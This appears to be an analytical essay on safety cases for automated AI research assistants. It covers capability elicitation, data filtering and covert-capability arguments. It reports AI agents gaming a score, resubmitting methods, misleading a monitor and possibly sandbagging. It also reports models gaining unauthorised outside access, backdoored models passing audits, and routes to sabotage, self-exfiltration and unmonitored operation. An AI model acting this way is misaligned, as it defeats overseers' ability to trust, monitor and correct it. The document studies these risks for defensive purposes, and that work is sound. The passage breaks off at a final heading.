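This view requires testers to run the assistant at a strength at least equal to what researchers will use, but researchers normally have far more computing power than testers. An assistant might work on alignment problems for months on thousands of processors, while the test of its hacking ability lasts only a weekend.

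Part of the answer is that testers don't have to repeat the research. They need the finished harness, the tools and the training data, all of which are easy to copy once they exist, and enough computation for a limited number of dangerous tasks. They can also measure how the score changes with the budget. If four budgets, each double the last, give scores of 40, 44, 46 and 47, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if that pattern continues, no budget will take the assistant past 48. If the scores are instead 40, 44, 48 and 52, the gains show no sign of levelling off, and three more doublings at the same rate would take the assistant to 64, above the threshold of 60. In that case, the researchers should not have a budget that large.

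Extrapolating like this is reasonable over a few doublings but mostly a guess over ten, particularly if a very long run lets the assistant do something it could not do at all in a short one, such as build its own library of attack tools.

Developers could also devote more computation to testing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as it monitors. A developer willing to use that much on monitoring could presumably use a few percent on testing. If it isn't willing, the first view implies that the testers' budget limits how hard the researchers may run the assistant.

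### If the assistant improves its own elicitation

A good research assistant may be better than its users at designing harnesses. During a long run it might write new tools, reorganise its notes or work out a better way to divide a problem among copies of itself. Because the assistant would make these changes rather than a researcher, nobody would check them against the list of triggers.

The developer could lock the harness and require a person to approve every change. This might work well, but an argument that depends on the lock is partly a control argument, and it would fail if the assistant could get around the lock.

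Testers can keep the inability argument intact by allowing self-improvement in the test. They give the assistant the dangerous task, the same freedom to rewrite its harness as it has at work, and at least as much time. Any improvements it invents then count towards its score. Testers can start from a copy of the working assistant, including the tools and notes it has built up over the preceding weeks, so they don't have to wait for it to reinvent them. The test still depends on the assistant trying. If it looks hard for improvements when debugging an experiment but not when attacking a practice network, the testers face the problem of sandbagging again and have to rely on fine-tuning to remove it.

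Speed is a more serious problem. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, warn that once AI systems automate AI research, capabilities may rise faster than human evaluators can follow, and people may no longer understand the research well enough to know what to test for. In the formula, g rises and the permitted wait shrinks. Automated tests would help, and OpenAI already uses them for routine checks, but the most informative tests are slow. The browser attack that OpenAI's experts got Astra to produce took more than a day of running time, and they then had to work out what it proved.

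### Whether testing can set an upper limit at all

Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also reject the first view's central idea. They argue that behavioural tests cannot establish upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation has drawn out a model's best performance. Their main example is a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times, an increase that few developers would have set a wide enough margin to cover.

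A supporter of the first view can reply that nobody should base a safety case on the first scores from a new benchmark, and that testers who kept improving their scaffold, as Goemans and colleagues require, would have found much of this gain themselves. That seems right, but it also means that the size of a safe margin depends on how much elicitation testers have already done, so a developer cannot apply the margin from one test to another.

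The disagreement about misuse by people is narrower than it first appears. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could work in principle if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and they mention that evaluators may have advantages, such as access to models without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune. They doubt that current testing is good enough, or that companies can stop determined states from stealing their weights. When an assistant is used only inside a company, testers have all these advantages over colleagues who might misuse it, but the weights can still be stolen.

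They see no comparable solution for a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out. Fine-tuning could reveal abilities that people know how to demonstrate, but people cannot write examples of attacks that nobody has thought of.

This last point is weaker for some harms than for others. In hacking, a computer can check whether an attack worked, so testers can train the model by rewarding successful attacks, without human demonstrations, and it may discover methods the testers don't know. It is much harder to automatically score how well a model could deceive its overseers over several months or pass hidden signals to other models. The first view's bounds are therefore more trustworthy for harms whose success a machine can check than for harms that consist in escaping notice.

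Developers have also misjudged their own models in practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

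That break-in happened during testing, and the first view cannot avoid this kind of risk, because testing an assistant above its working strength means building and running a more dangerous system than the researchers need. This hardly matters far below the threshold, but close to it the test needs its own safeguards. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation from the internet and other networks, and monitoring of every evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. The developer then relies on inability to keep everyday research safe and on control to keep the tests safe. This position is coherent, but if the safeguards are good enough for the strongest setup, the developer might be able to do its research under them too.

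If an honest test of a new harness leaves no margin, the developer has to give up either the harness or the argument that the assistant is too weak to be dangerous, unless the developer can find another improvement that helps the research as much and adds less danger.

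## Second view: gain usefulness in ways that add little danger

Some improvements to an assistant add much less danger than others for the same gain in research. Supporters of the second view want developers to look for these, instead of making the assistant better at everything and then testing how dangerous it has become. With the invented 15-point margin from earlier, three specialised upgrades that each added 10 points of usefulness and 2 of danger would still leave 9 points of margin, but the view depends on whether such upgrades exist.

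This approach is usually called differential improvement. A developer can try it by giving the assistant narrow problems that a computer can grade, by training skills that matter more for safety than for harm, or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. The developer still needs to test the assistant, but if the approach works, the assistant should get more research done before it reaches a capability threshold.

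### Problems that a computer can grade

If a computer can grade the work, the assistant doesn't have to be right often. If one idea in 50 beats the best known method, 150 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing one, and the grader picks it out. A model with mediocre judgement can therefore do good research on such a problem, and a mediocre model is easier to keep below the thresholds.

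In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

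The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they worked out the correct label for some test items by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. On coding problems, they ran the code to see if it worked instead of learning from the weak teacher. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics and coding data. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

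Anthropic's follow-up in August 2026 covered more problems and made cheating harder. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Four were failures of honesty: deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Another four were social bias, privacy violation, power seeking, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. The last two were jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets harmful help from the model, and prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing.

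In the harness, four agents first search the literature and write a shared survey. Five research agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, then work on the same failure in parallel. In each round, an agent reads the survey, a leaderboard and its notes on its earlier attempts, and chooses a method. It must write a short paper describing the method before seeing any results. One monitor checks the code for banned shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model, and another checks that the code matches the paper. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes to a forum that all five agents can read. The rounds continue until the scores level off or 48 hours have passed.

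On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rises from 0.50 to 0.91 has closed 82% of the gap to 1.0. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if the score on even one benchmark does not improve. The evaluator also rejects any method that significantly lowers the model's performance on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

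The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations.

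Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had already written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 in total, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

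The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents kept the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, so the agents had almost nothing to beat. On the other four, they needed 8.6 hours. The result is stronger evidence that agents can search through many ideas quickly than that any one of their ideas is better than a person's. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 that did not.

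The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the study found cheating in 39 of those attempts (2.4%). After each run, a monitor read the record of every attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some attempts fell into more than one of these categories. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. But Opus 4.8 was reviewing its own kind of work, so it may have missed some cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a model that did try might avoid it more often.

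They also ran the harness on sycophancy with one part missing at a time. Without the shared forum, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the literature review, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was run only once, and the two starting figures differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect, so chance could explain much of this. The internet result would be the most useful to a developer following the second view, because internet access makes many harms easier. If more runs confirm it, the developer could remove internet access with little loss to this kind of research.

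In another experiment, a weaker model trained a stronger one, which is closer to what developers want from automated alignment researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's normal alignment training. The two models are close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general capability index. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods, and it had to address all ten failures together without significantly worsening any of them. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The true difference may be larger, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that measured the gap, and the audit covers only those ten failures.

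These results support only half of the second view. They show that narrow tasks can make an assistant useful, but the study did not measure dangerous capabilities. Its tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following checked for damage to the models being trained, so they can't show whether the harness makes Opus 4.8 better at hacking. The harness might, because a computer can also check whether an attack works, and five agents with a shared leaderboard could search for attacks in much the same way.

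Narrow tasks help the argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous only if a weaker model can do them well enough. Restricting a stronger model to harmless tasks is a safeguard, and it doesn't reduce what the model is able to do. Researchers could test how weak the model can be by running progressively weaker models in the same harness, on both research tasks and dangerous ones. They would then know how much research a developer can get at each level of danger.

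### Skills that matter more for safety

Current training depends heavily on abundant data and reliable feedback, as Anthropic points out, so models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can check by experiment or proof. Reducing the risks of advanced AI involves many such tasks, including judging how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. These tasks require conceptual reasoning, of which philosophy is the standard example. It means using argument to work through questions that have little evidence and no practical way to verify an answer.

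Some researchers therefore propose improving conceptual reasoning before other abilities, so that AI systems can help with this work before they become dangerous in other ways. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses which abilities a developer should aim for in a system that will take over safety work. It also considers handing over the work one task at a time. A developer could then rely on an assistant for some questions that are hard to check while people handled the rest.

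To train the skill, researchers first need to measure it. Epoch AI describes a dataset called LMCA, made by Redwood Research, with 560 texts that defend a position, 1,461 arguments against them, and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments. A model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. Two philosophers who disagree about a conclusion can still agree that a particular objection to it is weak, so the ratings can be useful even when nobody knows the right answer. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to use such ratings to improve models as well as test them.

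This view assumes that training this skill will leave dangerous abilities mostly unchanged, which is doubtful. Suppose a model needs a conceptual reasoning score of 70 to be useful. With ordinary training, models reach 70 when their hacking score is 65, which is above the threshold of 60. An earlier model has a conceptual reasoning score of 60 and a hacking score of 55, and the developer gives it special training that adds the missing 10 points.

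| Hacking points the special training adds | Final hacking score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | The inability argument still holds |
| 7 | 62 | Less dangerous than the ordinary model, but over the threshold |
| 10 | 65 | No safer than the ordinary model, and it arrives sooner |

The special training improves the balance of abilities as long as the hacking score rises by less than 10, but the inability argument holds only if the score rises by less than 5.

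There are reasons to expect a good deal of transfer. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on conceptual reasoning at Redwood Research, concedes in MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* that many of the relevant skills also cause AI risk. He mentions coding and some kinds of forecasting, which AI companies already have strong incentives to improve. Techniques for better thinking have also had broad effects before. Asking a model to think step by step helped on many kinds of problem and led toward reasoning models, though it had seemed like a modest prompting trick.

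The training probably transfers least to harms that depend on specialised knowledge, such as growing a virus. It probably transfers most to AI research, where people constantly have to decide which experiments are worth running and what an ambiguous result means, so it might bring an assistant to an AI research threshold earlier. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* promises a longer explanation of why the work benefits safety in particular. Running dangerous-capability tests before and after the training would measure the transfer directly.

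### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can filter the model's pretraining text to take out knowledge that the research doesn't need, such as how to handle dangerous pathogens. The alternative is unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the filtering of training data on models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The test questions covered biology related to biological weapons but were harmless in themselves. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which left over 90% of documents unflagged. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

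The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the dangerous subject they scored close to chance, at least in the format where answers were hardest to guess. The researchers had to design these tests carefully, because a model could get 46% on the original multiple-choice test just by picking the longest answer.

An inability argument has to hold after further training, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. People can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring back the knowledge, although it quickly reversed the effects of the unlearning method used for comparison. A research team will mostly fine-tune its assistant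 on unrelated material, such as records of machine learning experiments, so filtering suits a research assistant better than unlearning.

Anthropic has also tried filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This lowered the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to the baseline of random guessing, while preserving its useful abilities.

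Removing whole documents also removes the harmless text inside them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering also made the model slightly worse at biology.

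In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. Every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical research papers. These are the results for a model with about one billion parameters, along with the damage to biology (higher numbers are worse).

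| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed to catch up | Increase in error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

Catching up took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after document filtering, and at the sizes Glarou and Jaggi tried, this advantage was greater for larger models. But the 2.09 million tokens needed to catch up are only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training. Anyone able to fine-tune a model could train on that much text if they had it. For real weapons knowledge, getting good text may be harder than doing the training. O'Brien and colleagues note that just producing the harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost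 over $200,000.

A developer may also want to keep the knowledge for some users, such as a laboratory that works on vaccines. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model extra groups of neurons, one for each dangerous subject. When the model trained on virology, they mostly updated the virology group and often froze the rest. Deleting the group afterwards removed virology about as well as filtering would have. With four subjects, one training run produced 16 possible versions of the model. For an inability argument, the developer should delete the group from the research assistant's copy, because the model still has the capability if someone can switch the group back on.

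This method also works better than filtering when some data is mislabelled. A filter that misses dangerous text lets the model learn from it, and a stricter filter throws away more useful text. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their data, their method isolated the dangerous subjects better than filtering did. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found the same advantage for a related method when some labels were wrong. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, moves dangerous knowledge into removable parts of a model and compares this with nine unlearning methods. Only its method kept the knowledge removed after later fine-tuning.

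Comparisons with unfiltered models can make removal look more complete than it is. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts on the removed subject but are still better at it than smaller models. A safety threshold is an absolute level, so a frontier model could be far worse at virology than its unfiltered counterpart and still be above that threshold. The experiments stop at 6.9 billion parameters, and many use harmless substitutes for dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the modular method has not been used in any production model, and that the evidence for it comes from predicting text, not from doing tasks.

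Filtering training data also seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts because these come from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes does not depend on particular facts. A developer might remove most of virology from an AI research assistant without affecting its work, but could not remove programming or machine learning, which the assistant needs for that work and would also use to write an attack or speed up AI research. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

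### How documents put the knowledge back

A filtered model can use a fact it never learned, with no further training, if someone supplies a document containing it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for non-experts to answer without the abstracts, but the filtered models answered well when given the right abstract.

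An unlearning method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models worse at using the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with filtering. But no combination they tried held up when they fine-tuned the model and also gave it the documents.

This is a serious limitation for a research assistant, whose job includes reading papers. In the August study, the literature review appeared to contribute more than the shared forum. The developer could replace web search with an offline library that leaves out the dangerous papers, and the August result on internet access suggests that this might reduce usefulness only slightly. But a thief or an insider could add the papers back, so the developer should test the model with the documents it might obtain.

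The same possibility is less worrying when the documents are easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can retrieve dangerous information, a person could use the tool without the model. The model then adds only its help in selecting, explaining and combining the documents, although a capable research assistant may be very good at all three. Filtering is most valuable for knowledge that is scattered, hard to find or not in any document a user could supply.

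### Research that nobody can grade

Even if these methods keep danger low, they may not produce the research that developers most need. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much important alignment work has no clear standard of success. They contrast crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, with fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

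Alignment research has to end in an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). A developer can't test this by giving the model a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so it has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they reveal. The benchmarks in the August study are also substitutes, so an agent can raise every score without anyone knowing how much safer the model would be in use.

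Combining the results requires judgement too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer starts at even odds and each paper halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability is about 5%. That is about fifty times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any individual paper.

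Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test for scheming. Agents produce more work than people can review carefully, and copies of the same model tend to share blind spots. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first clear sign of one might be the deployment of a misaligned model.

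The August study takes this argument into account. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks so that they could judge a fix by an objective score rather than by fallible human judgement. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. Wen and colleagues similarly want to hand well-specified problems to agents so researchers have more time for vague ones. This is a good use of scarce human time even if agents never make the final judgement.

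In practice, a task that seems crisp can contain many fuzzy decisions. An agent that looks for misbehaviour, for example, has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. The August harness also could not yet work on some failures. Chen and colleagues mention problems too new or rare to have benchmarks, and problems that appear only when a model has worked for days. An agent could not try hundreds of fixes for such a problem at 30 minutes each.

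Better conceptual reasoning might help with the fuzzy work, but training it runs into the same difficulty. If experts are systematically wrong about a question, a model trained to agree with them will learn their error. LMCA reduces this problem by having experts judge individual arguments, which they may do more reliably than judging a whole conclusion. This resembles scalable oversight, in which people judge a hard question by breaking it into easier parts. Bowkis and colleagues think this could be useful, but say existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine the parts when their uncertainties are correlated. Another option is to train on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to the hard one. To confirm that it had, someone would need to grade the hard task or have a reliable theory of how skills generalise.

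A developer could end up with many tested fixes but no reliable way to decide whether they are enough. People can decide this as long as they can follow the research. If the research becomes too hard for them to follow, the developer will want an assistant with broad research ability and good judgement. Such an assistant is much harder to keep below every threshold than one that works on narrow problems.

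## Third view: let research ability rise and argue only that the model cannot act covertly

On the third view, a developer that needs an assistant with broad research ability and good judgement could argue only that the model can't do serious harm without someone noticing. The developer would no longer try to show that the model is weak at research, hacking or planning. It could make the model as good a researcher as possible, provided the model stays bad at concealment.

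Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this argument at length. It covers the company's models as of July 15, the most capable being Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 externally, so its users were the company's own staff. These models were already strong at research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

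### What the model is supposed to be unable to do

A misaligned model working inside a powerful organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. The first four are close to a research assistant's ordinary work. The model could hold back effort on safety research, sabotage particular results, leave hidden flaws in code for a future misaligned model to use, or tamper with that future model's training data. It could also copy itself to outside computers, run unmonitored inside Anthropic, or interfere with other AI developers or governments.

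Anthropic had given up the broader inability argument by April. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concluded that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, might manage every task on the list (then six items long) if it was unmonitored, had enough computation, and could fail and try again. Anthropic still claimed that the model could not do these tasks covertly and reliably.

Covert capabilities are a model's abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight its developer relies on without being noticed. The first claim in the August argument is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic had looked at three kinds of covert capabilities in April.

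Opaque reasoning means working through a complex problem without leaving a readable trace. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read this text, called the chain of thought. Researchers have often caught models leaving out unflattering information, so Anthropic doesn't assume that the text is complete or honest. It claims only that if the text never mentions a subject, the model probably hasn't used the text to reason about that subject step by step. Any reasoning about the subject must then have happened inside single passes through the network, which limits how sophisticated it can be. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests that the original wording did not contain a hidden code, at least in mathematics.

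Secret keeping means acting on something without mentioning it. A model might be able to carry out a simple secret task without writing anything down, but still give itself away by bringing it up. The third kind is careful and decisive action, in which the model recognises a rare good opportunity and leaves all the bad ones alone.

### How the other claims depend on this one

The August argument divides the risk from naturally arising misalignment into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part,

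risk = probability × expected harm × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this is an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so the result depends entirely on how Anthropic estimates the terms.

For unknown misalignment, the estimates rest heavily on Anthropic not having seen any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned in many situations. If a misaligned model would be bad at hiding, tests and monitoring would find signs of misalignment 95% of the time, so finding none lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it would be good at hiding, and they would find signs only 10% of the time, finding none lowers the chance only to about 9%.

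Anthropic can't be certain whether its model is good or bad at hiding. If it is 90% sure that the model is bad at hiding, a clean record lowers the suspicion to about 1.5%, and two-thirds of that comes from the one-in-ten chance that the model hides well. More clean records would do little to reduce that part, so better evidence about covert capabilities would help much more.

The argument from experience relies on the same assumption. Anthropic reasons that earlier models showed no severe, widespread misalignment, and that similar training should produce similar models. But an earlier model that could hide its misalignment would also have shown none.

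The model's inability to act covertly also supports the claims about preventing harm. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times before it caused a catastrophe, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. If monitors have an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 97% chance of catching at least one in ten. At 2% per attempt, that chance is only 18%.

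According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities. One of the main limitations listed in the August report is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. For the worst case, an unknown misalignment that affects most of what a model does, Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz doubts even this, because misalignment that widespread would already have escaped detection, and a developer is unlikely to prevent harm from something it failed to notice.

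### Why a good researcher may be a bad conspirator

Failure matters much less in research than in concealment. An assistant can do its job by trying fifty ideas and finding one that works, but if it tries to sabotage fifty experiments, being noticed once probably ends its chance. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time. It could be a very productive assistant if someone checked its work and sent back the mistakes. But a covert plan that would be noticed if any of its 40 steps went wrong would succeed about 1.5% of the time.

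Writing out their reasoning also helps models do research. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did better on software engineering when it had more computation for reasoning, and could handle much longer mathematics problems with written reasoning than without. Researchers also want the written reasoning because they have to check the assistant's work. As long as a model needs to think in readable text to do anything difficult, making it better at difficult research need not make it better at doing difficult tasks in secret.

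The April results give this view some support. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview far better than its earlier models at autonomous research and engineering. In one test of secret side tasks, the model completed a few per cent undetected while writing long chains of thought, up from almost none. A second test, which Anthropic considers closer to how its staff use the model, showed no consistent change. In a third, the model had to protect a password through a long conversation, and it did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Over this one generation, research ability seems to have risen much faster than the ability to conceal.

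The third view would leave a developer plenty of room to improve the assistant. Under the first view, a research harness that raised the hacking score from 50 to 62 would have ended the inability argument. Under the third, the developer could keep the harness if the model using it was still bad at hiding what it did. The third view also avoids the main weakness of the second, because the developer doesn't have to restrict the assistant to problems a computer can grade.

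### An inability that needs someone watching

An inability argument, as Goemans and colleagues define it, has to hold "even absent any safeguards". The claim that the model cannot act covertly doesn't meet that condition, because being unable to hide only stops the model if someone is monitoring it. In the diamond example, the robber can walk to the table and pick up the diamond but can't do it quietly, so the owner is safe only if somebody in the house is awake.

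The earlier constraint can show the difference. Let C(m, e, o) be how well model m, running with elicitation e, can act unnoticed under oversight o. The developer needs

C(m, e, o) < T for every e in E,

where T is now the level of concealment at which the argument fails. A developer can break this condition without touching the model or its harness, for instance by reviewing less code to save time or moving the assistant to a system that its monitors don't cover. The condition also gives no protection if someone steals the weights and runs the model with no oversight at all.

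The third view combines an inability argument with a control argument. That is not a flaw in itself, since a developer with a powerful assistant would want monitoring anyway, and ordinary monitoring is more effective on a model that is bad at hiding. But the combined argument holds only if the monitoring works. Most of Anthropic's monitoring is automated. Mowshowitz quotes the company's description of a system in which AI monitors read the records of internal use, filters remove false alarms, and researchers review around 50 of the most concerning records a week.

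A developer can miss serious incidents even when a model hides nothing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic didn't discover until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

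Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. It judged the actions misaligned but narrow in scope, since the models never pursued anything beyond the exercises they had been given and in some cases tried to stop. The incidents are therefore not evidence of strong covert capabilities. However, they do count against the inference that misconduct will be noticed if a model lacks such capabilities, because one model's overt misconduct went unnoticed for about seven months. In the invented example, the 95% chance of seeing signs assumed both that the model was bad at hiding and that someone looked in the right place.

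Mowshowitz makes much the same criticism, asking whether Anthropic can be sure it would notice. The company could reply that these tests were built by an outside partner and that it monitors everyday internal use more closely. The distinction is fair, but developers also use research assistants to build and run tests, so they have to monitor the tests too.

### Testing for an ability to hide

Covert capabilities are also unusually hard to measure. Anthropic called its April evidence only moderately strong, partly because none of the tests closely matched the harms on its list. It also said some tests might have been too hard because they put the secret in the model's instructions, and a model may be more likely to reveal a secret it was given that way than a goal it already had. A model with its own hidden goal might therefore do better than the tests suggest.

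The model might also fail these tests on purpose, which is called sandbagging. On the first view, testers deal with this by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous ability itself. Anthropic did not do this for secret keeping. It expected that the obvious method, rewarding the model for getting past a monitor that reads its reasoning, would produce unrealistically high scores. It tried prompts designed to bring out the model's best performance and a version of the model trained to refuse less, and neither raised scores noticeably. This makes it less likely that ordinary refusals explain the low scores, but it does not rule out sandbagging.

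Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely. Scores on the secret side tasks followed a plausible upward trend from one generation to the next, and a sandbagging model would have had to imitate that trend without revealing the plan in its reasoning. The argument is reasonable, but it partly assumes what the tests are meant to establish, namely that such a model couldn't keep the plan out of its reasoning. Anthropic was also surprised that Opus 4.6 beat the newer model on two of the tests.

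In a separate exercise, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to misbehave under particular conditions of use, and its alignment audit did not catch the problem. The company noted that such a model would do no harm under its current patterns of use, because those conditions didn't arise. They could arise if Anthropic introduced a new tool or scaffold. This result is more worrying for a developer that keeps changing its research setup, as research teams do all the time, because a model's clean record in an old setup is weaker evidence of how it will behave in a new one.

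### From "very low" to "low"

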